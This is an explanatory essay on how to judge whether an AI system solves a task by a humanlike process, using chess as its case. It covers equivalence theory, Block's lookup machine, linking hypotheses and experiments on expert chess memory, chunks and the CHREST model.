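# How to test whether an AI solves a task the way humans do, with expert chess as the test case

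## What it means to solve a task in the same way

Two systems can give the same answer to a problem but reach it in different ways. Psychologists faced this difficulty when they began to write computer programs as theories of human thinking, and it arises again with AI systems that match or beat human experts. Output match is agreement between two systems' final answers, however they reached them. Process similarity is the degree to which they reach those answers through the same kinds of intermediate steps, representations and limits. Output match is easy to count, but to assess process similarity, researchers rely on process measures, which are observations such as recall, gaze, thinking time or the pattern of errors that should reveal how a system reached its answer.

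In one chess example, Black's king stands in the corner behind two of its own pawns, with a rook close by. White has a knight near the king and a queen on an open diagonal. White moves the queen to the square beside the king. The king cannot take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's last escape square, and the knight moves in to give checkmate.

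A master knows this pattern, the smothered mate, and finds the queen move almost immediately. A search engine finds it by search, which means explicitly examining sequences of future moves. It lists White's legal moves, Black's replies and White's answers to those, and picks the queen move because that line ends in mate. A policy network is a neural network that takes a position and assigns each move a probability. A good one puts most of the probability on the queen move after a single pass through its layers, without search.

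All three play the same move, but whether they find it in the same way depends on what counts as the same way. The master probably checks that the rook must capture and that the knight then mates, which is a small search. The network's layers may hold some information about the later knight move. The labels "pattern" and "calculation" are too coarse to determine whether the three find the move in the same way.

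### Levels and kinds of equivalence

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementational level is the hardware. In chess the problem is to choose a good move, the procedure might be to match remembered patterns or to work through a tree of moves, and the hardware is neurons or silicon. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a machine could be humanlike at one level and not at the others. People who ask whether a program plays like a master aren't asking about its hardware. Matching outputs is a similarity at the computational level, but the debate is mostly about the algorithmic level.

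Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* explains two terms that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced for the middle level. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent when they also run the same procedure on the same architecture. A system's architecture is the set of basic operations from which it builds everything else it does.

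Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes a numerical example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. A program that computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n would produce these outputs, since the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. So would a program that ends with + (2n − n) in place of + n. The two programs give the same output for every input, but only the second doubles n and then subtracts n from the result. Flanagan accepted both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of what happens between input and output.

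Under Buller's definition, two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if each intermediate state S of one corresponds to exactly one state f(S) of the other, and if, whenever the first goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). This standard is too strict for comparing a master with a chess program, and very likely for comparing two masters, so it is more useful as the far end of a scale of similarity.

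### Pylyshyn's tests

Pylyshyn looked for evidence in the unintended by-products of thinking. Relative complexity evidence compares difficulty. If a program works as people do, the problems that are hard for people should also be hard for it. In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, for example, participants saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it was on the list. Their response times rose with the length of the list, so they were not taking in the whole list at once. They could have stopped searching when they found the digit or gone through the whole list every time. Both searches give the same answers, but they predict different response times. A search that stops at the digit covers only half the list, on average, when the answer is yes, so the times for "yes" should rise half as steeply as those for "no". The times rose equally, which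 suggests that people went through the entire list every time.

Errors are also evidence of how a task is solved. People who read a list of words tend to confuse the ones that sound alike, which suggests that they briefly hold the words as sounds. Intermediate states are harder to observe. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a participant to think aloud while working out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. They turned the transcript into a graph of 238 states of knowledge and inferred 14 rules from it. A program built from those rules accounted for about 80 per cent of the graph.

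Cognitive penetrability tests whether an operation is built into the architecture. A built-in operation should run the same way whatever the person believes, so if changing a belief changes the result in a way that fits the new belief, the operation is not built in. Dawson illustrates this with mental maps. Stephen Kosslyn had found that people who scan a memorised map in the mind's eye take longer to reach places further off, and inferred that mental images inherently have spatial extent. Liam Bannon repeated the task but asked only for the compass bearing from one place to the other, and said nothing about travelling there. The effect of distance disappeared, so it had apparently come from how people understood the task.

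Buller doubts that errors can help us choose between theories of an ability, because theories only count as rivals if they all reproduce the human errors. That is right in principle, but AI systems seldom match human errors that closely, and when they don't, we can still use their mistakes to tell them apart from people. Buller's doubt about thinking aloud is harder to answer. A person can report noticing that a rule applies, but the noticing results from many smaller steps, and different procedures could produce it.

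### A machine with stored answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes an extreme case of matching human output, an imaginary machine that holds sensible conversations only by looking up its replies. The number of conversations two people could type within an hour is huge but finite. Programmers pick out all those in which one party always replies sensibly and store them in the machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long test of conversation.

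In a chess version, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones's play is brilliant, but the grandmasters choose every move. Endgame tablebases are a working, partial version of Block's machine. They store the result, with best play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults them plays those positions perfectly without working anything out.

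An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. The size matters more when assessing a real program, because a program of ordinary size that handles positions nobody stored cannot be a complete table, though it may still be a collection of tricks. If the critic amends the definition so that intelligence requires sensible answers without an explosion of computation, Block points out that this concedes his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine.

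McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the verdict that a table-lookup machine has the intelligence of a toaster. An automatic procedure could in principle convert a computational model of a human mind into an enormous table, much as programmers trade memory for speed, and it is not obvious that the table would lack whatever the model had. McDermott adds that the table must store timings as well as words, since a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40803 divided by 203 will expect a longer wait the second time. This matters for process measures generally, because thinking time is also behaviour, and a machine can reproduce it without doing the thinking. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects on different grounds, arguing that the judgement that the machine lacks intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour,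 not its processing.

Block concludes that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, but that intelligence does not require human psychological mechanisms. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and enjoy their films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different. He says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. A chess program could therefore be intelligent even if it works quite differently from a person.

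### The same behaviour from different representations

Psychologists met a related obstacle in the 1970s, when they were arguing over whether people hold mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. A chess player, for example, might remember an endgame as a picture of part of the board, or as a set of facts about which piece attacks which. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural evidence alone could not settle the question. One cannot derive predictions from a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it, and a theorist can always adjust those processes to fit the behaviour.

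The proof starts with a model in which a process E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, a process T turns one representation into another, and a process D decodes a representation into a response. It assumes that a one-to-one mapping f, with a computable inverse f⁻¹, turns each representation I into a representation f(I) in a different format. A rival model using the new format encodes each stimulus S as f(E(S)), replaces T with T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹, and replaces D with D* = D ∘ f⁻¹. T* translates a representation back into the old format, applies T, and translates the result into the new format. Whenever T takes I₁ to I₂, T* therefore takes f(I₁) to f(I₂), and the two models give the same response to every stimulus. Because they also pass through matching states, the rival can reproduce the response times, provided that its operations run fast enough to leave time for the translations.

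In practice, two plausible models can work differently and still predict the same human behavior. For example, people take longer to judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed when the tilt is larger. One model rotates a grid of filled and empty cells a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright. Another stores a list of statements about lines and angles and changes the number for the angle. Both models predict the same response times because they change the angle by the same small amounts.

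The argument rules out less than it seems to. Anderson's two models go through corresponding states in the same order, as Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires. Behaviour doesn't determine the format here, and Anderson shares the feeling that the distinction between two such models is "almost meaningless". However, he counts serial versus parallel processing among the undecidable questions, and that looks like a difference in the steps themselves. The guarantee also holds only if f preserves every distinction the original model makes, so it doesn't cover systems that discard different details. If a player stores familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks, and loses details that a program's full copy of the board retains, a memory test can reveal the difference.

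### What narrows the choice

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. One fallacy Hayes-Roth listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. He held that differences in representation can change performance in kind. Anderson himself had allowed for other sorts of evidence, and would have let decisive physiological data settle the question. In 1978 nobody could determine the format of a thought by examining a brain. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every number inside and change some of them to see whether the output changes. This is a large advantage, but the numbers are still hard to interpret. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that the layers and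 other parts of such a network do not map cleanly onto psychological constructs such as working memory.

Limits on resources also help rule out models. Anderson discusses evidence that people match complicated shapes as fast as simple ones, but slow down as verbal material grows more complex. A model that used a single format for both could reproduce that result only by running slower than it could, which would be an odd design for a mind. But arguments from efficiency are limited, because it can be hard to tell which process is more efficient. Buller cites Sternberg's participants, who searched the whole list even after passing the target, as proof that the brain wastes effort. Dawson reports that the exhaustive search was the more efficient one in Sternberg's own model. Which of them is right depends on how much time or effort each elementary operation takes, and reaction times alone do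 not reveal that.

One can also ask how a system could have learned its procedure. No child could acquire Block's table from experience. More realistic theories should also explain how the procedure is learned, and so should comparisons with AI. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large, fixed body of text, while people learn by acting in the world and from one another. Shah and colleagues warn that even when a model's learning curve resembles a child's, the resemblance is only a correlation. They recommend changing the model's training and checking whether its development changes as the theory predicts.

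### Linking machine quantities to human ones

Any comparison of a program with a person also needs an assumption about which quantity in the model stands for which measurement of people. Shah and colleagues call this a linking hypothesis. Response times, for example, require one because a procedure on paper takes no time, and once it runs, its speed depends on the machine. Buller therefore concludes that a psychologist who uses response times must compare the number of steps in the program with the number of seconds the person takes, and must have some reason to think that the rankings by steps and by seconds are commensurate.

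Reading research shows that a language model can be better at predicting text without being more like a human reader. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it after the preceding words, and researchers usually link higher surprisal to longer reading times. Larger models do not always predict reading times better, even when they predict text better.

A newer link pairs a person's thinking time with the number of tokens in a reasoning trace, the text that many language models now write before their answer. This link fails if the trace merely justifies an answer the model had already reached, or if its length reflects an instruction about format. Another newer link pairs the places where people look with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. A network computes many sets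 of these weights at once, whereas a person looks at one place at a time, so researchers have to choose which weights to use or how to average them. Shah and colleagues stress that a strong fit under one link may vanish under another. A finding that a model "thinks longer on hard problems, as people do" therefore depends on the link as well as the model.

### Which humans, and how alike

Ying and colleagues call a model's performance human-level if its scores equal or exceed people's, and humanlike if it shows similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. To check whether benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, reflect what people think, they put 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement to 117 participants. On average, participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. On one test,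 which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A model with a perfect score on that test would be unlike most people. Chess moves are less a matter of opinion than these judgements, but comparing a model with people still requires data from people, and a single correct answer is a poor substitute.

The comparison must also specify which people the AI is compared with. Beginners and grandmasters approach the same position differently, and a grandmaster plays differently with three minutes on the clock than with two hours, so an average over all of them may not describe anyone. Process similarity is therefore a matter of degree. An AI's similarity to humans can be high in the errors it makes but low in its thinking time, or high when compared with club players but low when compared with masters.

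A system can also solve a task the way people do while using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often give a good answer without working the problem through. Beginners at chess learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, that knights belong near the centre and that one should castle early, and strong players go on using such rules. A network that relied on them would resemble people in that respect. An alien heuristic, one that people do not use, is evidence against process similarity. A language model would have one if it chose a move because those characters often follow the preceding ones in game records, regardless of where the pieces stand.

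### Chess as the test case

Chess has an unusually good measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player's rating rises when their results are better than the ratings predicted and falls when they are worse. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The title of grandmaster requires a rating of 2500. Ratings from different pools of players, such as those of a website and the international federation, are not interchangeable.

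Centipawn loss measures the quality of a single move. An engine evaluates the position after the best move and after the move played, and the loss is the difference in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move keeps an advantage of 0.80 pawns and the player's move leaves 0.30, the loss is 50 centipawns. The figure depends on the engine and on how deeply it searches. A loss that matters a great deal in a level position may also hardly matter when the player is a queen ahead. Rating and centipawn loss both measure results, so two players with the same rating and the same average loss may make their mistakes in entirely different positions.

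The programs fall into three kinds. A conventional search engine, such as Stockfish, examines a huge number of positions, cuts off lines that cannot affect its choice, and scores the positions where it stops, now with the help of a small neural network. A self-play network with search, such as AlphaZero or Leela Chess Zero, learns from games against itself. Its network proposes likely moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to decide which lines to follow. Researchers can also switch off the search and let the policy network, the part that proposes moves, play alone. The third kind, such as Maia, is a network trained on human games to predict the move a person would play. In Marr's terms, it differs from the other two already at the computational level, because its task is to find the likely human move, including blunders, while theirs is to find a strong move.

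These programs and human players can start from exactly the same position, with the same legal moves and no hidden information. Many other comparisons lack that advantage. To give language models a well-known visual reasoning test, for example, researchers had to turn its shapes into digits, and Shah and colleagues say only that this "arguably" preserves the demands of the original. Chess partly shares this problem, since a language model usually receives the position as text and a person sees a board. But researchers can also use millions of recorded human games, often with the time spent on each move, and decades of psychological studies of what players of known strength remember, where they look and what they say while they think.

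## Memory experiments with chess players

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. The stronger players did not consider more moves or look much further ahead than the weaker ones. A memory task separated them clearly. De Groot showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, took it away, and asked the player to set it up on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, a good club player, placed barely half.

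Players don't need to memorise positions at a glance to win games, so their recall is a by-product of how they perceive a board. This makes recall a useful process measure, but it is relevant to play only if what players recognise also helps them choose a move.

### Chase and Simon's experiments

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated de Groot's task and added a way of dividing a reconstruction into parts. They tested a master, a Class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner. In the memory task, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it with no time limit. If there were mistakes, the player cleared the board, looked at the position for another five seconds and tried again. In the copying task, the original stayed beside the player, who could glance at it as often as necessary. The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces and the endgames 12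 to 15. Chase and Simon also made random positions by scattering the pieces from real ones over the board.

After one look at a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. In endgames the figures were about eight, seven and four. On random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and the master had no advantage. A better general memory would have helped the master with random positions too, so the advantage on real positions had to come from familiar arrangements of pieces.

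The master still fell short of de Groot's best players, who had correctly put back 23 or 24 of 25 pieces. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the cause, because some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without this problem, the master's score rose to 81 per cent, against 49 for the Class A player and 33 for the beginner. The master recognised four of the nine from known games, always within a second. The master's recall was only slightly better for these four than for the other five (83 against 79 per cent), so remembering particular games explains little of the overall score.

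Chase and Simon used the copying task to find the chunks, assuming that a player picks up one chunk at each glance. Pieces that a player placed without looking back usually followed one another within two seconds, while a new glance took about three. The memory task has no glances to count, so they treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

The table illustrates this with an invented reconstruction. Chess notation names each square by its column (a to h from White's left) and its row (1 to 8 from White's side). The table's last column uses the five relations that Chase and Simon recorded: attack, defence, proximity (adjacent squares), same colour and same type of piece.

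| Piece placed | Seconds since the previous piece | Relations to the previous piece |
|---|---|---|
| White king, g1 | – | – |
| White pawn, f2 | 0.9 | defence, proximity, colour |
| White pawn, g2 | 0.4 | proximity, colour, type |
| White pawn, h2 | 0.4 | proximity, colour, type |
| White knight, f3 | 1.3 | defence, colour |
| Black pawn, d6 | 3.1 | none |
| Black pawn, e5 | 0.5 | defence, proximity, colour, type |
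| White rook, d1 | 4.0 | none |
| White queen, d2 | 1.2 | defence, proximity, colour |

The two long pauses divide the nine pieces into three chunks: a castled king with its pawns and knight, a pair of linked pawns, and a rook behind a queen. According to Chase and Simon, the player holds only three labels in short-term memory, and each label points to a pattern in long-term memory. Finding the next pattern takes about two seconds, and each further piece in it takes a fraction of a second.

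The five relations provide a check on the boundaries, because they play no part in drawing them. Two pieces picked at random from a position have none of the relations 32 per cent of the time. In the memory task, this was true of only 3 per cent of the pairs that players placed within two seconds of each other, but of 26 per cent of the pairs with a longer pause between them. Across all combinations of relations, the quick pairs resembled pairs placed within one glance in the copying task (a correlation of 0.89), and the slow pairs resembled pairs separated by a fresh glance (0.91).

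That study tested only three people, and the master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated both tasks on a computer with 26 players. After subtracting the time taken to move the mouse, they found that players placed about 80 per cent of pieces within two seconds of the previous one if they had not looked back at the original position in between, compared with only about 1 per cent if they had.

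The two-second rule is less reliable for a single reconstruction. If the knight in the example had taken 2.3 seconds, the rule would have made it a separate chunk. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) identified chunks without timing. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together, with no others in between, on two attempts at the same position. One participant recalled six pieces together both times, but the two-second rule split them into three chunks because the rook and the king had taken too long.

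### Fifty thousand chunks

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a program they had written, MAPP, to estimate how many patterns a chess master knows. MAPP learned patterns of pieces, recognised them in new positions and kept a pointer to each one in short-term memory. It recalled more of a position than Class A players did, but less than masters did. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that a program would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match the best players. Later authors usually give the figure as 50,000, which is comparable to the number of words an educated adult knows.

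This estimate is loose because recall rises slowly as patterns are added. In a later program, recall grew with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so each equal improvement required multiplying that number by the same factor. A small error in the target recall score therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of patterns.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 2,500 chunks might be enough. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 has the same relations to its pawns as a black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Both arrangements have a mirror image on the queenside. If players store the relations rather than the squares, one chunk could cover all four cases.

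Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested whether players' chunks record exact squares or only relations between pieces by reflecting positions. Reflecting a position from top to bottom swaps White's and Black's formations, and reflecting it from left to right moves a king from g1 to b1. Both reflections keep all the attacks and defences and almost never change who is winning. If chunks contained only relations, players should recall the reflected positions as well as the originals. Gobet and Simon also ran a program whose chunks always specified exact squares, and its recall fell by an average of 11.4 percentage points when they reflected positions from left to right.

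The 25 human players lost 10.3 percentage points on average. Masters fell from 77.3 to 62.9 per cent, experts (the level just below master) from 49.7 to 38.6, and Class A players from 34.5 to 27.5. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma had found similar effects by moving parts of positions. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players recalled the moved quarters worse than random positions. When he combined quarters from four different games and left each in its original place, they recalled the result about as well as a real position.

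Location therefore matters, so Holding's theory in its pure form is wrong. The evidence that colour matters is weaker, because exchanging White's and Black's formations did not reliably reduce the players' recall. Holding's proposal to halve the number of chunks by ignoring colour may be closer to the truth than his proposal to ignore location.

### Random positions and several boards

Strong chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks reported Chase and Simon's result as a complete loss of the expert's advantage. Chase and Simon's own theory predicted a small advantage, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns should occasionally find one by chance among scattered pieces. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest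 group had recalled more than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece from random positions, compared with about five more from real ones. Most of the individual experiments had been too small to detect the difference on random positions.

Players forget little of a position when something interrupts them, and this was harder to explain. If they held the position only as a few labels in short-term memory, another task should displace those labels. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before reconstructing a position, and gave some of them other work in the meantime. Recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even finding the best move in a different position did little to reduce it.

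Players can also recall several boards shown one after another. Gobet puts the usual limit at four or five boards, with about 60 per cent of the pieces correct. Gobet and Simon trained one player to link each position to the name of a famous player, and that trainee recalled up to nine boards and replaced as many as 160 pieces. The original theory predicted much poorer recall because it assumed that short-term memory holds about seven small chunks and that storing anything new takes several seconds.

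### Templates and CHREST

Gobet and Simon revised the theory by adding templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For example, positions from a familiar opening might share a dozen pieces on the same squares but differ in where one rook stands. A master would recognise the shared pieces as a unit and enter the rook's square in a slot. Building a template takes a long time, but filling its slots takes a fraction of a second. A single template can represent a whole board, and the details can survive an interruption because the template is in long-term memory.

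The theory exists as a computer program called CHREST. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters trained it on about 50,000 positions from master games. The program takes in the pieces within two squares of where its simulated eye rests and sorts them through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on features of the position. Each branch leads to a node that stores a pattern.

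Suppose the program reaches a node that stores a white king on g1 and pawns on f2 and g2. If the board also has a pawn on h2, the program adds it to the pattern. If the next board has the pawn on h3, that position conflicts with the stored pattern, so the program creates a new branch and node. The program adds a slot to a pattern of at least five elements when more than three nodes below that pattern share a square, a type of piece or a smaller chunk. The slot holds that kind of information.

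In the recall test, CHREST is shown a position for five simulated seconds. It places a pointer to each pattern it recognises in a visual short-term memory that holds three pointers. Placing each pointer takes 250 milliseconds, and adding to a stored pattern takes two seconds. Creating a new node takes about eight seconds, so the program cannot do it during the test. Its recall depends mainly on how much of the board its three best patterns cover.

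This leads to the prediction that human masters should produce a few very large chunks, rather than the more numerous groups of four or five pieces that Chase and Simon found in 1973. In Gobet and Simon's computer version of the task, the masters' largest chunk averaged 16.8 pieces, while the largest chunk recalled by Chase and Simon's master had seven. The earlier figure may partly reflect how many pieces fit in a hand, because players in the 1973 study could pick up several at once.

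Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested 12 people with both the physical board and the computer. Participants recalled no more than three chunks in most cases, and masters' chunks reached 15 pieces on the computer. The limit of three fits the revised theory, but the equipment affected chunk size, which shows that the measured size of a chunk does not directly reflect what is in memory.

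*In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) tested the theory's predictions about learning by training two people who knew virtually nothing about chess to memorise positions over 15 sessions. Their recall and the size of their chunks followed power curves, growing quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as the theory predicted.

### Rival accounts of expert memory

In Holding's own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), masters search better, judge positions better and know more. They remember the gist of a position as a variation on a familiar type, not as a set of chunks. Holding also objected that recognising patterns could suggest only the first move, not the analysis that follows. Gobet and Simon replied that, in Chase and Simon's account, a player who imagines a move also recognises patterns in the resulting position, and these suggest the next move. The reply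 is fair, but it means that recall of the position on the board captures only part of what players recognise while they think.

In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a third explanation, called long-term working memory. They argued that experts build a retrieval structure, which in chess is something like a mental board with a place for each of the 64 squares. This structure lets them store the locations of pieces in long-term memory almost at once.

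Gobet points out that these theories disagree about random positions. SEEK predicts no advantage for experts, because scattered pieces do not belong to any familiar type. The mental board theory predicts a large advantage, because the board has a place for every piece. Chunk and template theories predict a small one. After seeing a random position for a few seconds, masters recall about 5.5 pieces and the weakest players 2.6. Even after a minute, masters place only about 17 of the 26 pieces.

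That is strong evidence against a mental board that can store any piece quickly. Gobet also considers a version in which players store whole patterns in the retrieval structure, which fits the results better. But this version is so similar to chunking that researchers can no longer use random positions to distinguish the two. Gobet helped create template theory, and some of the predictions he attributes to its rivals are his own interpretations of theories stated only in words.

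Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang, however, stated their prediction in advance. Their constraint attunement hypothesis (1998) is that experts remember material better to the extent that it obeys constraints that matter in their field and that they attend to. The hypothesis doesn't specify a mechanism. A real chess position obeys many constraints, which come from the rules, the tactics and the players' plans. An ordinary random position still obeys a few, because it contains the pieces of a real game, such as one king on each side. Experts could gain a small advantage from knowing which pieces to expect. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed choosing the pieces at random as well as their squares. They expected the expert advantage to disappear, and noted that Gobet and Simon's theory predicted a small advantage.

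### The test with 36 players

Gobet and Waters ran the experiment with 36 players, from weak club players to seven grandmasters. The players saw each position for five seconds. The positions included real ones, ordinary random ones, and ones with one third or two thirds of the pieces randomised. Others were truly random, and some of these broke the most basic rules of chess, with a king missing or three knights of the same colour. The table gives the percentage of pieces that each group recalled correctly.

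| Players | Real positions | Ordinary random | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Stronger club players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Weaker club players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Stronger players recalled slightly more pieces even from truly random positions, with a correlation of 0.34 between rating and recall. After controlling for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters found that an extra 100 points on the British rating scale, roughly the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster, corresponded to recalling 5.2 percentage points more of the pieces, or about 1.25 pieces. CHREST had predicted 6.1 percentage points. The stronger players were not better with the mouse and did not report trying harder. They also did not place more pieces wrongly, which they would have done if they had simply guessed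 more.

The effect is small, and the grandmasters recalled slightly less than the group below them. Still, the hypothesis predicted no advantage, and chunks should produce a small one.

Gobet and Waters kept CHREST's time and memory limits from an earlier study, but chose the number of nodes in each of four versions so that its recall of real positions matched one of the four groups of players. This guaranteed agreement on real positions. On the other four kinds of position, the program's averages still accounted for 88.5 per cent of the variation in the human averages.

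CHREST matched human results worst on positions with one third of the pieces randomised, where it predicted that grandmasters would recall 53 per cent and they recalled 28. Some players said they had concentrated on a small part of the board whenever a position looked wrong, and CHREST came closer to the human results when the experimenters restricted it to two rows. But the experimenters had not recorded each player's strategy, so this explanation is a guess. The version that matched the grandmasters also had 300,009 nodes, six times the usual estimate of 50,000, so the number of chunks a grandmaster is thought to know depends heavily on the program used to estimate it.

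### Do experts store abstract relations?

Masters can describe a position without mentioning particular squares. They may say that Black has a "bad bishop", meaning one that moves on squares of the same colour as several of Black's pawns. The bishop and pawns can stand in many different places, so chunks tied to exact squares do not obviously explain how players see what such positions have in common.

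Linhares and Freitas raised this objection to Chase and Simon's evidence. According to Gong and colleagues, Linhares and Freitas looked only at pairs of pieces within chunks and found no significant difference between stronger and weaker players in the pattern of attacks, defences and other relations. If expertise consisted of better chunks, one might expect these relations to differ. Chase and Simon's own figures are consistent with this finding. The relations within a glance were almost the same for the master and the beginner, with a correlation of 0.95.

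Peter Lane and Fernand Gobet accepted the finding but not the conclusion, replying that all players use "the same perceptual building blocks". On this view, experts differ from other players in the number and size of the patterns they know, while the relations that join neighbouring pieces can be the same for everyone. This is consistent with chunking theory, but it means that the relations are evidence that chunks exist and not evidence of expertise.

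Gong and colleagues compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. The two groups' chunks of real positions differed in almost every respect, and among the rated players the largest chunks grew with rating. But their method also found groups of pieces in the recall of the non-players, who had no chess patterns to draw on. Anyone can evidently group pieces by colour or closeness, so a cluster in a reconstruction does not by itself show that the person learned it from chess.

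Experiments on classifying positions have not settled whether experts represent positions by their abstract relations. Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at matching positions that shared such relations. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the instructions had told players to look for them. Linhares and Brum replied that only the experts could follow those instructions. Both points can be true if players have several kinds of representation and use whichever suits the task, as Charness suggested.

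The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes a more recent argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang that experts' recall depends partly on strategic knowledge, such as recognizing a bad bishop, as well as on familiar patterns. The mirror experiment is compatible with this, because it shows that chunks tied to specific squares contribute to recall but doesn't rule out that players store other knowledge too.

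### Recall in a network

The best-known result is the gap between real and random positions, but it does little to decide between the theories because they all predict that experts will remember real positions better. The informative experiments changed positions in ways for which the theories made different predictions. Reflecting a board from left to right keeps the relations between the pieces but changes the squares they occupy. Choosing the pieces at random removes the constraints that experts could exploit and leaves only accidental patterns. CHREST made numerical predictions, so the experimenters could also test whether an effect was the predicted size.

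The same task would be pointless for most chess networks. People have to rely on memory because the board disappears, but a network receives the whole position as input, and a language model can refer back to the text of a position for as long as it remains in the input. To make recall informative, an experimenter would have to impose a memory bottleneck. After the network had processed a position, its internal activity could pass through a channel too narrow to carry 25 separate pieces. A second network, with no access to the board, would then reconstruct the position from the channel's output.

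CHREST's limit of three patterns is one model for such a bottleneck. The experimenter could adjust the bottleneck's width until the network recalled real positions as well as players of a given rating do, then keep it fixed for reflected and random positions. The experimenter would also need to check the second network, because if it had learned from master games, it could fill in the pawns in front of a castled king without having received any information about them.

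Almost any system that learns to compress real positions will compress random ones badly, so better recall of real positions is weak evidence that an AI remembers chess the way people do. Its memory would resemble theirs more closely if its recall fell by about ten percentage points when positions were reflected left to right, fell little or not at all when White and Black exchanged formations, and rose on random positions by about one piece for every 400 Elo points.

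## Unfamiliar positions given to AI systems

A chess network receives the whole board as input and has nothing to recall, but experimenters can still rearrange the pieces and see how its moves change. Suppose two programs play equally well in positions from real games. One relies on patterns stored from such games, and the other works out each move from the rules. In positions that wouldn't arise in a real game, the stored patterns stop helping but the rules still apply, so the first program's play should worsen more than the second's.

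This reasoning holds only if the strange positions are no harder than ordinary ones, and they may well be harder for everyone. The rate of illegal moves is a useful process measure alongside centipawn loss because it seems to avoid this problem. Bishops move diagonally in every position, so a player who knows the rules should not break them more often just because the board looks odd.

### Common, novel and random positions

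*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested five language models on 1,500 positions. The 500 common positions come from openings, and each had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. To make the 500 novel positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and discarded any result that was in the database. These boards still have most of their pieces and much of a normal pawn structure. To make the 500 random positions, the program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, with a few rules to exclude impossible pawn placements and finished games.

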